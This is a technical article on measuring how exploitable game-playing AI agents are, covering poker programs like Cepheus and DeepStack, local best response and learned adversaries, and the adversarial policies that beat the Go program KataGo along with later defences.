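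PULPO did even better relative to its exploitability. Its strategy accepts larger worst-case losses to win more from weak opponents, and it won the bankroll event, which rewards total winnings against the field. It won 125 per hand from Littlerock, while Hyperborean.IRO won 70. The trade-off in the Kuhn example therefore also occurs in a game that people play.

Less exploitable programs can also do better in tournaments. When Johanson repeated the analysis in 2012, Slumbot had the lowest exploitability of the four programs he measured, at 91, and won both events. But the 2010 results show that the two rankings don't always match.

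Johanson and colleagues doubt that an opponent could win the full 135 from even the best of the 2010 programs without already knowing its whole strategy.

The new measurements also let programmers check how well they had simplified the game. The full game was too large for them to solve, so they grouped similar hands and solved the smaller game. Earlier experiments in toy poker had found cases where a finer grouping made the strategy far more exploitable. Johanson and colleagues found no sign that this was common in limit hold'em, where using more groups with the same method consistently lowered exploitability.

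Training a strategy for too long could make it more exploitable in the real game. As training continued, exploitability kept falling in the simplified game. In the real game, it fell quickly at first and then slowly rose, so the strategy was overfitting to the simplification.

Polaris, the program that narrowly beat professionals in 2008, could switch between several strategies. Its designers trained one of them as if every win paid 7 percent extra, to make it more aggressive against weak players. They expected this to make the strategy easier to exploit, but its exploitability was 227, lower than the 235 of the version trained on the true payoffs. Johanson and colleagues suggest that the change may have hidden some of the errors that came from grouping hands.

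### Cepheus and an "essentially solved" game

By 2012, Johanson had reduced exploitability to 26.6 mBB per hand using a simplified game that took about two terabytes of memory. He concluded that grouping hands would not reduce it to 1 mBB per hand, the level at which his team planned to declare the game solved. Cepheus, a program Bowling and colleagues announced in 2015, instead learned to play the full game, merging only deals that were exactly equivalent.

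Cepheus's strategy was computed with CFR+, a version of counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), in which a program improves by playing against itself. At every decision, CFR keeps a running total, called regret, of how much more each action would have earned than the strategy did. It gives more probability to actions with higher positive regret. CFR+ never lets regret fall below zero, so an action that did badly early on can return as soon as it becomes useful, without first having to offset a large negative total. The computation ran for 68.5 days on 200 machines and used 900 core-years.

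The final strategy has an exploitability of 0.986 mBB per hand. Bowling and colleagues call a game "essentially solved" when a lifetime of play could not reliably distinguish the program's strategy from a perfect one. They imagine an opponent who plays a flawless best response for 70 years, at 200 hands an hour and 12 hours a day. That comes to about 61 million hands. The result of one hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so the threshold at 95 percent confidence is:

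1.64 × 5 / √(200 × 12 × 365 × 70) ≈ 0.00105 big blinds, or 1.05 mBB per hand

Cepheus is just under this. Over the 70 years, the perfect opponent would expect to win about 60,000 big blinds, but luck would typically move the total by about 39,000. Cepheus would have roughly a 6 percent chance of finishing ahead.

Measuring each seat separately also bounded the value of the game. As dealer, Cepheus wins at least 87.7 mBB per hand on average against any opponent. In the other seat, it loses at most 89.7 mBB per hand on average. The game's value to the dealer must lie between those figures, which proves that the dealer has an advantage.

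Researchers could then test their older programs against Cepheus, a nearly perfect opponent. In an extended version of the paper, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) played each of the programs below against it for two million hands, replaying the same cards with the seats swapped.

| Program | Exploitability | Average loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298 | 27.4 ± 2.9 |
| Hyperborean 2008 | 267 | 22.5 ± 2.7 |
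| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 18.9 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135 | 10.8 ± 2.5 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8.0 ± 2.4 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9.2 ± 2.6 |

Hyperborean 2009 lost less to Cepheus than its predecessor had but was much more exploitable. Its designers had solved the game in separate fragments, which allowed more detail but gave no guarantee against a worst-case opponent. The 2011 paper's graph of Hyperborean's steady progress omits 2009. Conversely, CFR-BR was about a third as exploitable as Hyperborean 2011 but did no better against Cepheus.

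Cepheus, like the uniform player in rock-paper-scissors, does not try to find weaknesses, so it is a poor detector of exploitability. Even the small losses in the table are hard to measure. Bowling and colleagues calculate that an ordinary match of 100,000 hands would have a 95 percent interval of 31 mBB, more than any program in the table loses on average. Human visitors to the Cepheus website lost far more. Among those who had played at least 500 hands, the strongest fifth lost 87 mBB per hand.

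An exploitability of zero doesn't rule out mistakes. Johanson points out that an equilibrium strategy may fold the strongest possible hand after a bet that no sensible opponent would make. A best response can't profit from this mistake, because making that bet would lose more overall than it gained from the fold. A weak opponent who makes the bet anyway still wins the pot when the strategy folds.

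### Exact measurement in current research

Researchers still test new methods on small poker games because they can score the results exactly. For example, *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) used language models to rewrite CFR and evaluated the new versions largely by exploitability in games such as Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, a bluffing game.

In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used exploitability to test programs that had been selected without it. A language model repeatedly edited the code of a search algorithm, which chooses moves by simulating many possible continuations. The system kept versions that got good results against a set of opponents. Other language-model workers wrote game-specific knowledge about which moves to try first, how to value a position,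 and how to guess the hidden cards or dice.

Calculating a best response requires the program's probabilities in every information set, but a search program only works them out when its turn comes. Li and colleagues therefore ran the search 20 times in each information set and averaged the results into a table. They then computed exact best responses to the table, whose probabilities can differ slightly from the program's. The results below are for 1,000 simulations per move, on the halved scale. CFR's figures come from only 100 rounds of training.

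| Method | Kuhn poker | Leduc poker | Liar's Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 0.458 | 2.374 | 0.781 |
| Standard search | 0.170 | 1.517 | 0.570 |
| New search algorithm | 0.124 | 0.952 | 0.566 |
| New search, with move and value knowledge | 0.151 | 0.907 | 0.475 |
| New search, with all three kinds of knowledge | 0.129 | 1.207 | 0.570 |
| CFR | 0.008 | 0.096 | 0.022 |

The new search algorithm was less exploitable than standard search in both games, although the difference in Liar's Dice was too small to be reliable. In Leduc poker, it was less exploitable with 100 simulations than standard search was with 1,000. Selecting for good results against other players therefore also improved worst-case play somewhat.

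The programs remained far from equilibrium, with the best search result in each game about 9 to 21 times as exploitable as CFR. In Kuhn poker, an agent that played perfectly as player 1 and used the king-only strategy as player 2 would score 0.111, better than every search program in the table. Yet in tournaments across more than 400 games, the new search algorithms had the highest average rating in all four groups of games, though in one group they were about level with standard search. They played against 15 other search methods, many of which probably share the same weaknesses.

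Li and colleagues trace the gap partly to how these programs handle hidden information. The search guesses the hidden cards, then plans as if that guess were correct, so its plans can rely on choosing different actions in situations that a real player can't tell apart. More simulations also push it towards always choosing one action, and a worst-case opponent can exploit that predictability.

The code for guessing hidden cards did not help overall. Averaged over all settings, it lowered exploitability by 0.008 in Kuhn poker but raised it by 0.059 in Leduc poker and 0.021 in Liar's Dice. Li and colleagues attribute this to the code treating an opponent's actions as clues to its cards. That worked against the opponents in training, but a best response can act deceptively and exploit those assumptions. The larger increases in the table are less certain because results varied widely between runs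 of the system.

Li and colleagues' method works only for games with up to about 100,000 information sets. Others have computed exact exploitability in larger games, for agents that can give their probabilities quickly. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, released software for computing exact exploitability in five large games and used it to compare more than 7,000 training runs. They found that learning methods based on game theory did no better than simpler, general-purpose ones. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports exact results for games more than 10,000 times the size of Leduc poker.

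An agent can be too slow for its exploitability to be computed exactly, even when the game is small enough. Bowling and colleagues have no exploitability figure for PsOpti4, a limit hold'em program from 2003, because the program takes too long to choose each action. When the game is too large, researchers often have agents play each other instead. *BluffJAX* (2026), a collection of games for training AI agents, reports exploitability for Kuhn and Leduc poker but compares its Texas hold'em agents by how well they perform in play.

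## Estimating exploitability in games too large to solve

Heads-up no-limit hold'em differs from the limit version only in that players can bet any amount up to all their chips. This raises the number of decision points from about 10¹⁴ to more than 10¹⁶⁰, far too many for a computer to calculate a best response. Go is larger still. In games like these, researchers build the best opponent they can and record how much it wins.

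Those winnings are a lower bound on exploitability. A best response wins at least as much as any other opponent, so for every legal strategy a:

exploitability(s₁) ≥ v₁ − u₁(s₁, a)

If the opponent plays both seats equally often, the two game values cancel. If it then wins 100 mBB per hand on average, the agent's exploitability across both seats is at least 100 mBB per hand. This bound holds regardless of how the tester found the opponent or whether it can beat anyone else.

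A failed attack is only weak evidence that an agent is hard to exploit. Against the skewed rock-paper-scissors agent, whose exploitability is 0.3, an opponent who always throws scissors gives a useless lower bound of −0.2. In a large game, a tester can try thousands of opponents that fail and still miss one that would win.

### Local best response

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, introduced a cheap attack called local best response. The attacker knows the agent's strategy but can't see its cards. It plays ordinary hands of poker as follows:

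1. At the start, treat every pair of cards the agent could hold as equally likely.
2. Each time the agent acts, multiply the probability of each pair by the chance that the agent would take that action with it. Then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule.
3. On the attacker's turn, calculate the chance of holding the better hand at the end, averaged over the agent's likely hands and all the cards still to come.
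4. Estimate the value of calling and of each bet on a fixed list, assuming that nobody bets again afterwards.
5. Take the action with the highest value, or fold if no value is above zero.

Suppose the pot holds P chips, the attacker must add c chips to call, and its chance of winning is w. Calling is worth wP − (1 − w)c. To value a bet of a further a chips, the attacker also needs f, the chance that the agent folds, and w′, the chance of winning against the hands the agent would keep:

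value of betting = fP + (1 − f) [w′(P + a) − (1 − w′)(c + a)]

In one example, all the cards are out, the pot is 10 chips, the attacker faces no bet, and the attacker's hand beats 60 percent of the agent's likely hands. Checking is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 chips. If the agent never folds, a bet of 10 is worth 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10 = 8, so the attacker bets. If the agent folds two-thirds of its losing hands and none of its winning ones, it folds 40 percent of the time, and the attacker beats only a third of the remaining hands. The bet is then worth 4, so the attacker checks.

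The lower bound is valid even though the assumption that betting stops is usually false, because the attacker plays by the rules and only its actual winnings count. But the assumption makes the attack greedy. Against an agent that always calls, with stacks of 200 big blinds, a best response waits for the last card and then bets everything on the better half of its hands, winning about 50 big blinds per hand. Local best response won only 34 because it bet everything as soon as its chance of winning passed one half. It won 49 when Lisý and Bowling made it check or call until the third of the four betting rounds.

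The attack needs the agent's probabilities for all 1,326 possible hands after every bet it evaluates. Computing these is slow for some programs, but others work out their strategy for all hands at once. The attack can also take less computation than a match. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians* (2026) still uses the method for no-limit hold'em. Testing one version of an agent there took about 12 CPU-hours, compared with about 120 for a match against the poker program Slumbot.

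### The 2016 poker competition

Baby Tartanian8 won the no-limit event at the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, ahead of Slumbot and Act1. The three were almost level, with a margin of less than 24 mBB per hand in every match between them.

Lisý and Bowling tested Slumbot and Act1 with local best response, along with two earlier Hyperborean programs. Baby Tartanian8's team could not take part before the paper's deadline. The four tested programs group similar hands together and plan for only a few bet sizes. When an opponent bets another amount, they treat it as one of those sizes. A fifth program, Full Cards, does not group hands, but it plans for only four actions: fold, call, bet the size of the pot, and go all-in (bet everything).

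The table shows how much the attack won, in mBB per hand, with each set of actions it could use. In the rows for the last two rounds, the attacker only checked or called before those rounds. The 95 percent intervals range from ±37 to ±152.

| Attacker's options | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot | Act1 | Full Cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call, all rounds | 721 | 522 | 407 | −424 |
| Four actions, last two rounds | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 | −536 |
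| 56 bet sizes, all rounds | 574 | 763 | 2,429 | 1,607 |
| 56 bet sizes, last two rounds | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 | 2,403 |

Every program that grouped hands lost more than 3,000 mBB per hand to this attacker in at least one setting, more than four times the 750 it would have lost by folding every hand.

Most of the losses came from grouping hands. The attack won 4,789 against Hyperborean 2014 using only bet sizes included in the program's strategy, so none of those winnings came from misinterpreted bets.

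A failed attack can be misleading. Against the program Full Cards, local best response lost 536 mBB per hand when it used only the four actions the program had planned for, although a full best response limited to those actions would have won 90. When local best response could use other bet sizes, it won 2,403.

A search that wins less when given more options has not found the best response, because a true best response can ignore the extra options. In the table, the attacker won 721 against Hyperborean 2014 when it could only fold or call, but 574 when it could also choose among 56 bet sizes. The attacker was placing large bets too early, which made Hyperborean fold before it had put much money in.

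*DeepStack* (2017) cites Slumbot and Act1 as proof that direct play can hide large differences in exploitability, reporting that Act1 lost about 1,300 mBB less than Slumbot to local best response. But both the size and direction of that gap depend on the attacker's options. When the attacker could use 56 bet sizes in all rounds, Act1 lost more than three times as much as Slumbot. Both programs are very exploitable, but these lower bounds can't establish which is more so.

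DeepStack, the program described in that paper, calculates a new strategy for the actual situation at each decision instead of storing a complete strategy for a simplified game. It uses neural networks to estimate what lies further ahead. It beat a group of 33 professionals by an estimated 486 mBB per hand. Local best response lost to it in all four settings tried, by between 383 and 775 mBB per hand. The paper acknowledges that these experiments "do not prove that DeepStack is flawless" and suggests that finding its weaknesses would take a more sophisticated search.

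*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020) reports that a later program, ReBeL, beat local best response by 881 mBB per hand, compared with 383 for DeepStack under the same restrictions. Both results leave the lower bound on exploitability at zero, so they don't show that ReBeL is less exploitable than DeepStack. Against ReBeL, the attacker lost more on average than it would have by folding every hand, so it was far from a best response.

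*PokaiTrainer* (2026) adapts the method to competitive Pokémon. It gives an opponent the agent's probabilities at every decision and lets that opponent choose the best immediate reply. One version of the agent, which chose moves by a form of UCT search, played evenly against a set of fixed opponents, but the informed opponent exploited it whichever method it used to turn search results into moves.

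### Learned best responses

Local best response relies on a rule of thumb about poker. Timbers and colleagues wanted a method that would work in almost any two-player zero-sum game, so they trained a new adversary for each agent. The agent's strategy is frozen, as in the exact calculation, so the adversary faces a single-player learning problem whose optimal solution is a best response to the agent.

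Their adversary combines learning with search. Before each move, it simulates hundreds of ways the game could continue. Each simulation draws the agent's hidden cards using the same Bayes' rule calculation as local best response, and takes the agent's replies from the agent's own strategy. The adversary tries moves of its own that look promising or that it has rarely explored. When a simulation reaches a new position, a neural network estimates the final result. Training improves these estimates and teaches the network to suggest the moves that the search favored, so later searches start from better suggestions.

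In small games, Timbers and colleagues could compare their adversary with an exact best response. They trained an agent for Leduc poker with A2C, a standard reinforcement-learning method, and matched it against a near-perfect opponent. The agent lost 0.72 a game in each seat, or 1.44 over the two seats. Against the same agent, their adversary won 4.46 over the two seats, close to the 4.78 that an exact best response would win. A best response wins 4.74 against an agent that plays at random, so the trained agent was no harder to exploit than random play, which the result against the near-perfect opponent did not show.

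The method did worse against a simple agent that always calls. In the first version of the work, from 2020, the learned adversary found only 69 percent of what a best response would win from this agent in limit hold'em. Local best response found 99 percent, because its assumption that betting will stop fits the agent perfectly. Against random play, the learned adversary found 99 percent and local best response 65 percent. In the version they published in 2022, Timbers and colleagues raised the adversary's figure against the calling agent to 97 percent. The agent had not changed, so the earlier shortfall was due to the adversary.

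The time an adversary takes to learn to exploit a strategy also gives some idea of how hard the weakness is to find. In Leduc poker, Timbers and colleagues tested a strategy produced by seven iterations of CFR+. It was almost exactly as exploitable as folding every hand, but the adversary took longer to learn to beat it than to beat the strategy that always folds.

For large games, they could only compare the adversary with other attacks. Against a reconstruction of the 2016 Slumbot, it won 1,259 mBB per hand using four actions. Local best response had won 4,020 with the same actions, but only after Lisý and Bowling had set it to wait for the last two rounds. Without that restriction, its best result against Slumbot was 763. The learned adversary therefore needed less knowledge of poker, but 4,020 is the better estimate of Slumbot's exploitability because it is the larger lower bound.

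The method also takes a lot of computation. In Leduc poker, it took 150 seconds to do what an exact calculation does in 30 millionths of a second. Each experiment in the 2022 version used about 128 of Google's AI chips to play games and four more to train the network.

### Attacks on AlphaZero

Timbers and colleagues also attacked their own versions of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learns board games by playing itself and searches ahead before each move. For Go, they trained one version that learned to judge positions from the final results of games and another that learned from its own estimates 25 steps later.

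The version trained on final results won only 23 percent of its games against the other, but it seemed to be less exploitable. An adversary trained against it won about 20 percent of games, compared with about 40 percent for an adversary trained against the stronger version. Timbers and colleagues present this as a case where head-to-head results and exploitability rank agents differently.

However, neither adversary's win rate showed that its target was exploitable. A copy of the target would win half the games if the two took turns moving first, which is more than the 20 or 40 percent that the adversaries won. These win rates show how much each adversary had learned by the end of training, but they don't give a useful lower bound on exploitability.

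They then made the adversary's task easier at first by starting it against AlphaZero with a single simulation per move. They raised this in steps to the full 800, and the adversary kept what it had learned at each step. It won about 90 percent of games. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, this puts AlphaZero's exploitability at 0.8 or more. Earlier adversaries had much lower win rates because they had not found the weakness.

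In chess, the adversary in the 2020 version learned to beat an AlphaZero agent that had trained for 50,000 steps, but not the same agent after 100,000 or more. Timbers and colleagues think it never found a first way to win, so it had no successes to learn from. Its failure did not mean that the chess agent played near-perfectly. With its full search, the agent could beat the Stockfish chess program at level 5, but not at any higher level.

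### Solly, a Liar's Poker agent

In Liar's Poker, each player holds hidden digits and bids on how many times a digit appears across all the hands. Players raise the bid until everyone else challenges it. If the bid is correct, the bidder wins one unit from each opponent, and otherwise pays one unit to each. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) trained an agent called Solly for small versions of the game and then trained adversaries against it.

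Their adversaries used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network learns to predict the long-run reward of each action. They learned by playing against Solly and needed no access to its probabilities. In the three-player game, each adversary learned to play in one seat while frozen copies of Solly filled the other two. Adversaries won about 1 unit a round from a version of Solly that had barely trained, but only about 0.25 from later versions. A player who won every round with a correct bid would earn 2 units a round.

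With three players, this score measures how much one player gains by abandoning Solly's strategy while the other two keep it. It doesn't bound how much Solly could lose if both opponents used other strategies.

In the two-player game, Solly won 44 percent of 1,000 hands against its adversary and 48 percent of 100 hands against experienced human players. It lost 12 units per 100 hands to the adversary (standard error 3) and 4 units per 100 hands to the humans (standard error 10). The loss to the adversary shows a real weakness, but the human sample is too small to tell whether the humans also found it or were evenly matched with Solly.

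Dewey and colleagues call their scores lower bounds on exploitability. They tried an adversary with layers four times as wide, and it did no better, so the original adversary's network was probably large enough. A different learning method could still find more exploitability.

### Choices in building an adversary

These attacks differ in what they need from the agent, how they find their moves and how much effort they take. The table includes a recent example from *NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026), which trained its adversaries with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method.

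| Adversary | Needs from the agent | Finds its moves by | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local best response | Probabilities for every possible hand | Looking one action ahead | No training |
| Timbers and colleagues | Probabilities, or an imitation of them | Search with a trained network | 100,000 training steps |
| Dewey and colleagues | Games against it | Deep Q-learning | 1 million game steps per seat |
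| Holeček and Lisý | Games against it | PPO, keeping the best of 10 attempts | 3,000 training steps per attempt |

Access to the agent's probabilities makes an attack easier, since the adversary can work out what the agent is likely to hold and how it will reply. A tester who sees only the agent's chosen actions can query it many times in the same situation and count the answers, or train a network to imitate it. This would also work for a language model that shows only its moves. An inaccurate imitation may weaken the attack, but the lower bound is still valid as long as the final games are against the real agent. Timbers and colleagues did something similar with AlphaZero, using its network without search in the adversary's simulations but playing the actual games against the full program with search.

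Search helps when a good simulator is available, because the adversary can test a reply before committing to it. Timbers and colleagues' search also has to list every possible value of the agent's hidden information, which is easy for two cards but impossible in games with too many possibilities. An adversary that learns only by playing games doesn't need this list, but it usually needs far more games to find a rare weakness.

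An adversary that starts with random moves may never win a game against a strong agent, as happened in chess. Timbers and colleagues suggest first training the adversary's network on games the agent plays against itself, so that the adversary can at least play sensibly. Another remedy is to train it against an opponent that gets gradually stronger, which worked in Go.

A curriculum can also leave the adversary with habits that no longer work. Martin and Sandholm (2023), in *ApproxED*, point out that a small change in a strategy can completely change the best response to it. If an agent plays rock 34 percent of the time and the other two moves 33 percent each, the best response is to always play paper. If it instead plays scissors 34 percent of the time and the others 33 percent each, the best response is to always play rock, and always playing paper loses on average. They train several responses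 at once, so that one can stay suited to one type of play while another adapts to a new one.

Running several attempts also protects against one that gets stuck. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), which deals with games between very large numbers of agents, trains two adversaries with different learning methods, adds a third that looks one step ahead, and reports the best result of the three. Holeček and Lisý train ten adversaries for each seat, keep the best one for each, and add the two results. They test each adversary over 100,000 games, so luck has little effect on the results. With only a few hundred games, the best of ten might just be the luckiest, and the tester would have to check its result in new games.

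### How attacks can mislead

To compare two agents, a tester has to attack both in the same way. Local best response wins 4,020 mBB per hand from Slumbot and 3,302 from Act1. A learned adversary wins only 1,259 from Slumbot. Comparing that result with the local best response result for Act1 would make Slumbot look much harder to exploit, because the learned adversary is a less effective attack.

Using the same method and budget makes the comparison fairer, but the lower bounds may still not be equally tight. Holeček and Lisý warn that their estimates are comparable only with others made on the same budget. They developed a way to train agents partly on games generated by a learned model, and tested it in a 13-card version of Goofspiel, a bidding game. Their adversaries won 0.168 over the two seats from agents trained with the model and 0.356 from agents trained without it, although individual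 training runs varied widely. Head-to-head matches between the two kinds of agent showed no difference. The adversaries' results are good evidence that agents trained with the model are harder for this adversary to exploit, but a stronger adversary might find large weaknesses in both kinds.

Restricting the adversary's actions can hide a weakness entirely, as it did for Full Cards. This risk is greatest when the restrictions match the simplifications used to train the agent, because the test then covers only the kinds of situations the agent trained on. In poker, a tester can reduce the risk by including bet sizes that were not used in training.

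An adversary may also win by exploiting the software that runs the game. In the 2020 Go experiments, the adversary kept playing until the board was almost full, while AlphaZero's network confidently predicted that AlphaZero would win. Both players then passed, ending the game, and the software awarded the win to the adversary. Human players would have removed the dead stones first and counted the game as a win for AlphaZero. The weakness is real under the software's scoring rules, but it would not help an opponent under the rules people usually use.

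Finally, an adversary can win because it is the better player. The half-trained chess agent lost to its adversary after 50,000 steps, but many competent chess players might have beaten it too. Its losses still give a valid lower bound on exploitability, which is defined without regard to why an opponent wins, but they don't show that the agent has an unusual blind spot. A tester can check for one by having the adversary play other opponents. An adversary that beats them too may just be strong, but one that loses to players whom the agent beats easily must be relying on something specific to the agent. The adversary that beat the Go program KataGo, for example, lost to amateurs.

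## Testing superhuman Go programs with trained adversaries

KataGo, a free Go program released in 2019, plays far better than the best humans. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary that wins more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo but loses to amateurs.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and the player who controls more of the board wins. Connected stones of one colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and a player captures a group by filling all of them.

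Like AlphaZero, KataGo learned by playing against itself (self-play), and it usually searches ahead before each move. The search relies on a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next move and estimates who will win. The number of visits measures how much KataGo searches. Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo's strongest network of 2022. They estimate that it plays like a weak professional without search and better than any human with more than about 128 visits per move.

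### Training against a frozen KataGo

In a game, the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. During training and play, it could also run KataGo's network on any position, but it had no access to the numbers inside it. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has at least this much access. KataGo's network stayed frozen during each attack.

The method closely resembled Timbers and colleagues' attack on AlphaZero. The adversary trained on its own moves in games against KataGo, and its search used KataGo's network to choose KataGo's replies. This ignores any search KataGo does before moving, but simulating that search would have multiplied the computation by KataGo's number of visits.

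The adversary started with a random network and at first lost almost every game. It could still learn from those losses, because KataGo's training method also teaches the network to predict details such as which player will own each point on the board. Its opponents got gradually stronger, as in the AlphaZero attack, but here the early ones were also old, weak versions of KataGo.

### The pass exploit

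The first successful adversary exploited the way computer Go is scored. When both players pass, the software scores the board as it stands, without first removing dead stones as human players would.

The adversary secures one corner and leaves scattered stones in the much larger area that KataGo controls. KataGo passes because its network rates the game as won. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game. The adversary scores its corner, while KataGo gets no points for territory that still has the adversary's stones in it. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network predicted a win by about 135 points on average after its final move, but KataGo lost by about 86 once the adversary passed.

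This adversary won 99.9 percent of its games when KataGo played without search. Training it took 0.13 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. But it could not beat KataGo with even a small amount of search (32 visits or more).

KataGo had trained under these scoring rules, and Wang and colleagues had switched off its options for human-style play. They fixed the problem with a hand-written rule that stops KataGo from passing while a move could still change the result. The adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. The patched program was nearly as strong as before. However, the rule created a new weakness in positions where the best move is to pass, and another adversary learned to exploit it.

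### The cyclic exploit

Repeating the attack on the patched program produced an adversary with a different strategy, which works as follows:

1. The adversary builds a small group that looks dead and lets KataGo take most of the board.
2. KataGo surrounds the small group, and its own stones join up into a ring.
3. The adversary gradually surrounds the ring from outside.
4. It fills the ring's last liberties and captures all of its stones, which decides the game.

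In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90 percent before move 10. The adversary began surrounding KataGo's ring of stones at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with simple moves that someone with a few months' experience might have found. In games like this, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, and often lowers its estimate only one move before the capture.

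David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggests that the network miscounts the liberties of a ring of stones. Information about liberties may pass from stone to stone around the ring and return to where it started, so that the network counts the same liberties several times and judges the ring safe. Experiments fit this idea, since changing one stone to break a ring can greatly change the network's evaluation, even when it hardly affects the score and doesn't change which groups are alive.

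More search made KataGo harder to beat, but the adversary still won most games at every level tested.

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096 | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The first two rows are for the patched program and the others are for the original. At 4,096 visits, the original did no better than the patched version, losing 97.3 percent of 1,000 games to the adversary. That result implies an exploitability of about 0.95 or more for KataGo, compared with at least 0.8 for AlphaZero on the same scale, where the maximum is 1. At 10 million visits the lower bound falls to about 0.44, although with only 50 games the adversary's true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58 to 83 percent. A search that large takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

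Wang and colleagues also looked at ten positions in which KataGo had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. However, an adversary trained against deeper search learned to set traps further ahead. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move, it still chose a losing move with a billion visits.

Training the cyclic adversary took 14 percent of the computation that Wang and colleagues estimated was used to train KataGo. A later, higher estimate of KataGo's training computation lowers this share to 10 percent. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with about half as much computation, already won 94 percent of games at 4,096 visits.

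### Ruling out a stronger player

Wang and colleagues checked whether the adversary was simply better at Go than KataGo by looking for a cycle in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats human players, and those humans beat the adversary.

A member of the team who was a novice at Go beat both the pass adversary and the cyclic adversary. The team then put the cyclic adversary on KGS, a public Go server, where it played more than 2,300 games and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. An Elo rating based only on its games against KataGo would have put it about 620 points above a superhuman program.

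The check was flawed because the adversary's search used KataGo's network to predict its human opponents' moves, so it prepared for the wrong replies. A better model of human play might have helped a little, but Wang and colleagues doubt the adversary would have won many more games. The adversary also did poorly against versions of KataGo that it had not trained to beat.

### Other programs and human attackers

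Without further training, the adversary won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These win rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat those programs, and the adversary's search still modeled its opponent as KataGo.

Human players transferred the exploit more successfully. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then used the ring strategy without computer help. On KGS, he won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked KataGo bot, which the team did not run. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat almost anyone. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move as well. Other players have used the strategy against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt.

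An attacker may therefore need access to only one program to find a weakness in another. FineArt is a closed program, but people could learn the strategy from games against KataGo. As far as Wang and colleagues know, players had studied KataGo for three years without exploiting either weakness. A larger pool of ordinary opponents might also have failed to reveal them.

### Patching and testing again

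From December 2022, Wu started 0.08 percent of KataGo's self-play games from positions taken from the cyclic attack. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 400 games against an updated KataGo that used search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the updated networks, and it won 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits. This training reduced its win rate against the 2022 network from 97 to 56 percent.

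In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) systematically tested three defences by training new adversaries against each defended program, instead of only replaying the old attack. The table shows some of their results. The last column gives the total computation used to train the adversary, including any earlier version it started from, as a share of the computation used to train the defended program.

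| Program under attack | Attack | Program's visits | Adversary's win rate | Share of computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, undefended | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo December 2023, trained on ring positions | New cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo December 2023, trained on ring positions | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo May 2024, with more attack positions | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
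| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Final-round cyclic | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained cyclic | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | New cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

KataGo's December 2023 network, which had trained on attack positions, never lost to the original adversary, but it lost to a retrained one that built a slightly different ring. It also had a weakness that does not involve rings, which Tseng and colleagues call the gift exploit. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and then needs to recapture one. Recapturing would repeat an earlier board position, which the rules forbid, so KataGo has to play elsewhere, and a group of the adversary's stones that seemed dead survives. The mistake is strange because KataGo trained with this rule, and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids.

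Wu added positions from both new attacks to KataGo's training in early 2024. By May, the retrained cyclic adversary's win rate had fallen from 65 to 3 percent, and the gift adversary won none of 200 games. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary that builds a larger ring. It won 75 percent of games against the May network at 4,096 visits and 56 percent at 65,536.

Tseng and colleagues started with the 2022 network and alternated between training it to resist an adversary and training the adversary to beat it again. In each defence round, 18 percent of the games were against the latest adversary and the rest were self-play, to preserve the program's general strength. With 256 visits, the program learned to win more than 95 percent of games against the adversary it was training on, and it also beat the earlier ones. After nine rounds, a final attack won 59 percent of games at 4,096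 visits and 42 percent at 65,536.

Tseng and colleagues also attacked the finished program with an adversary that had not taken part in those rounds. The adversary won 81 percent of games when the program used 512 visits, but only 4 percent when the program used 4,096. Searching more than its opponent does not fully explain the adversary's success at 512 visits, because it still won more than half its games when its own search was cut from 600 visits to 64.

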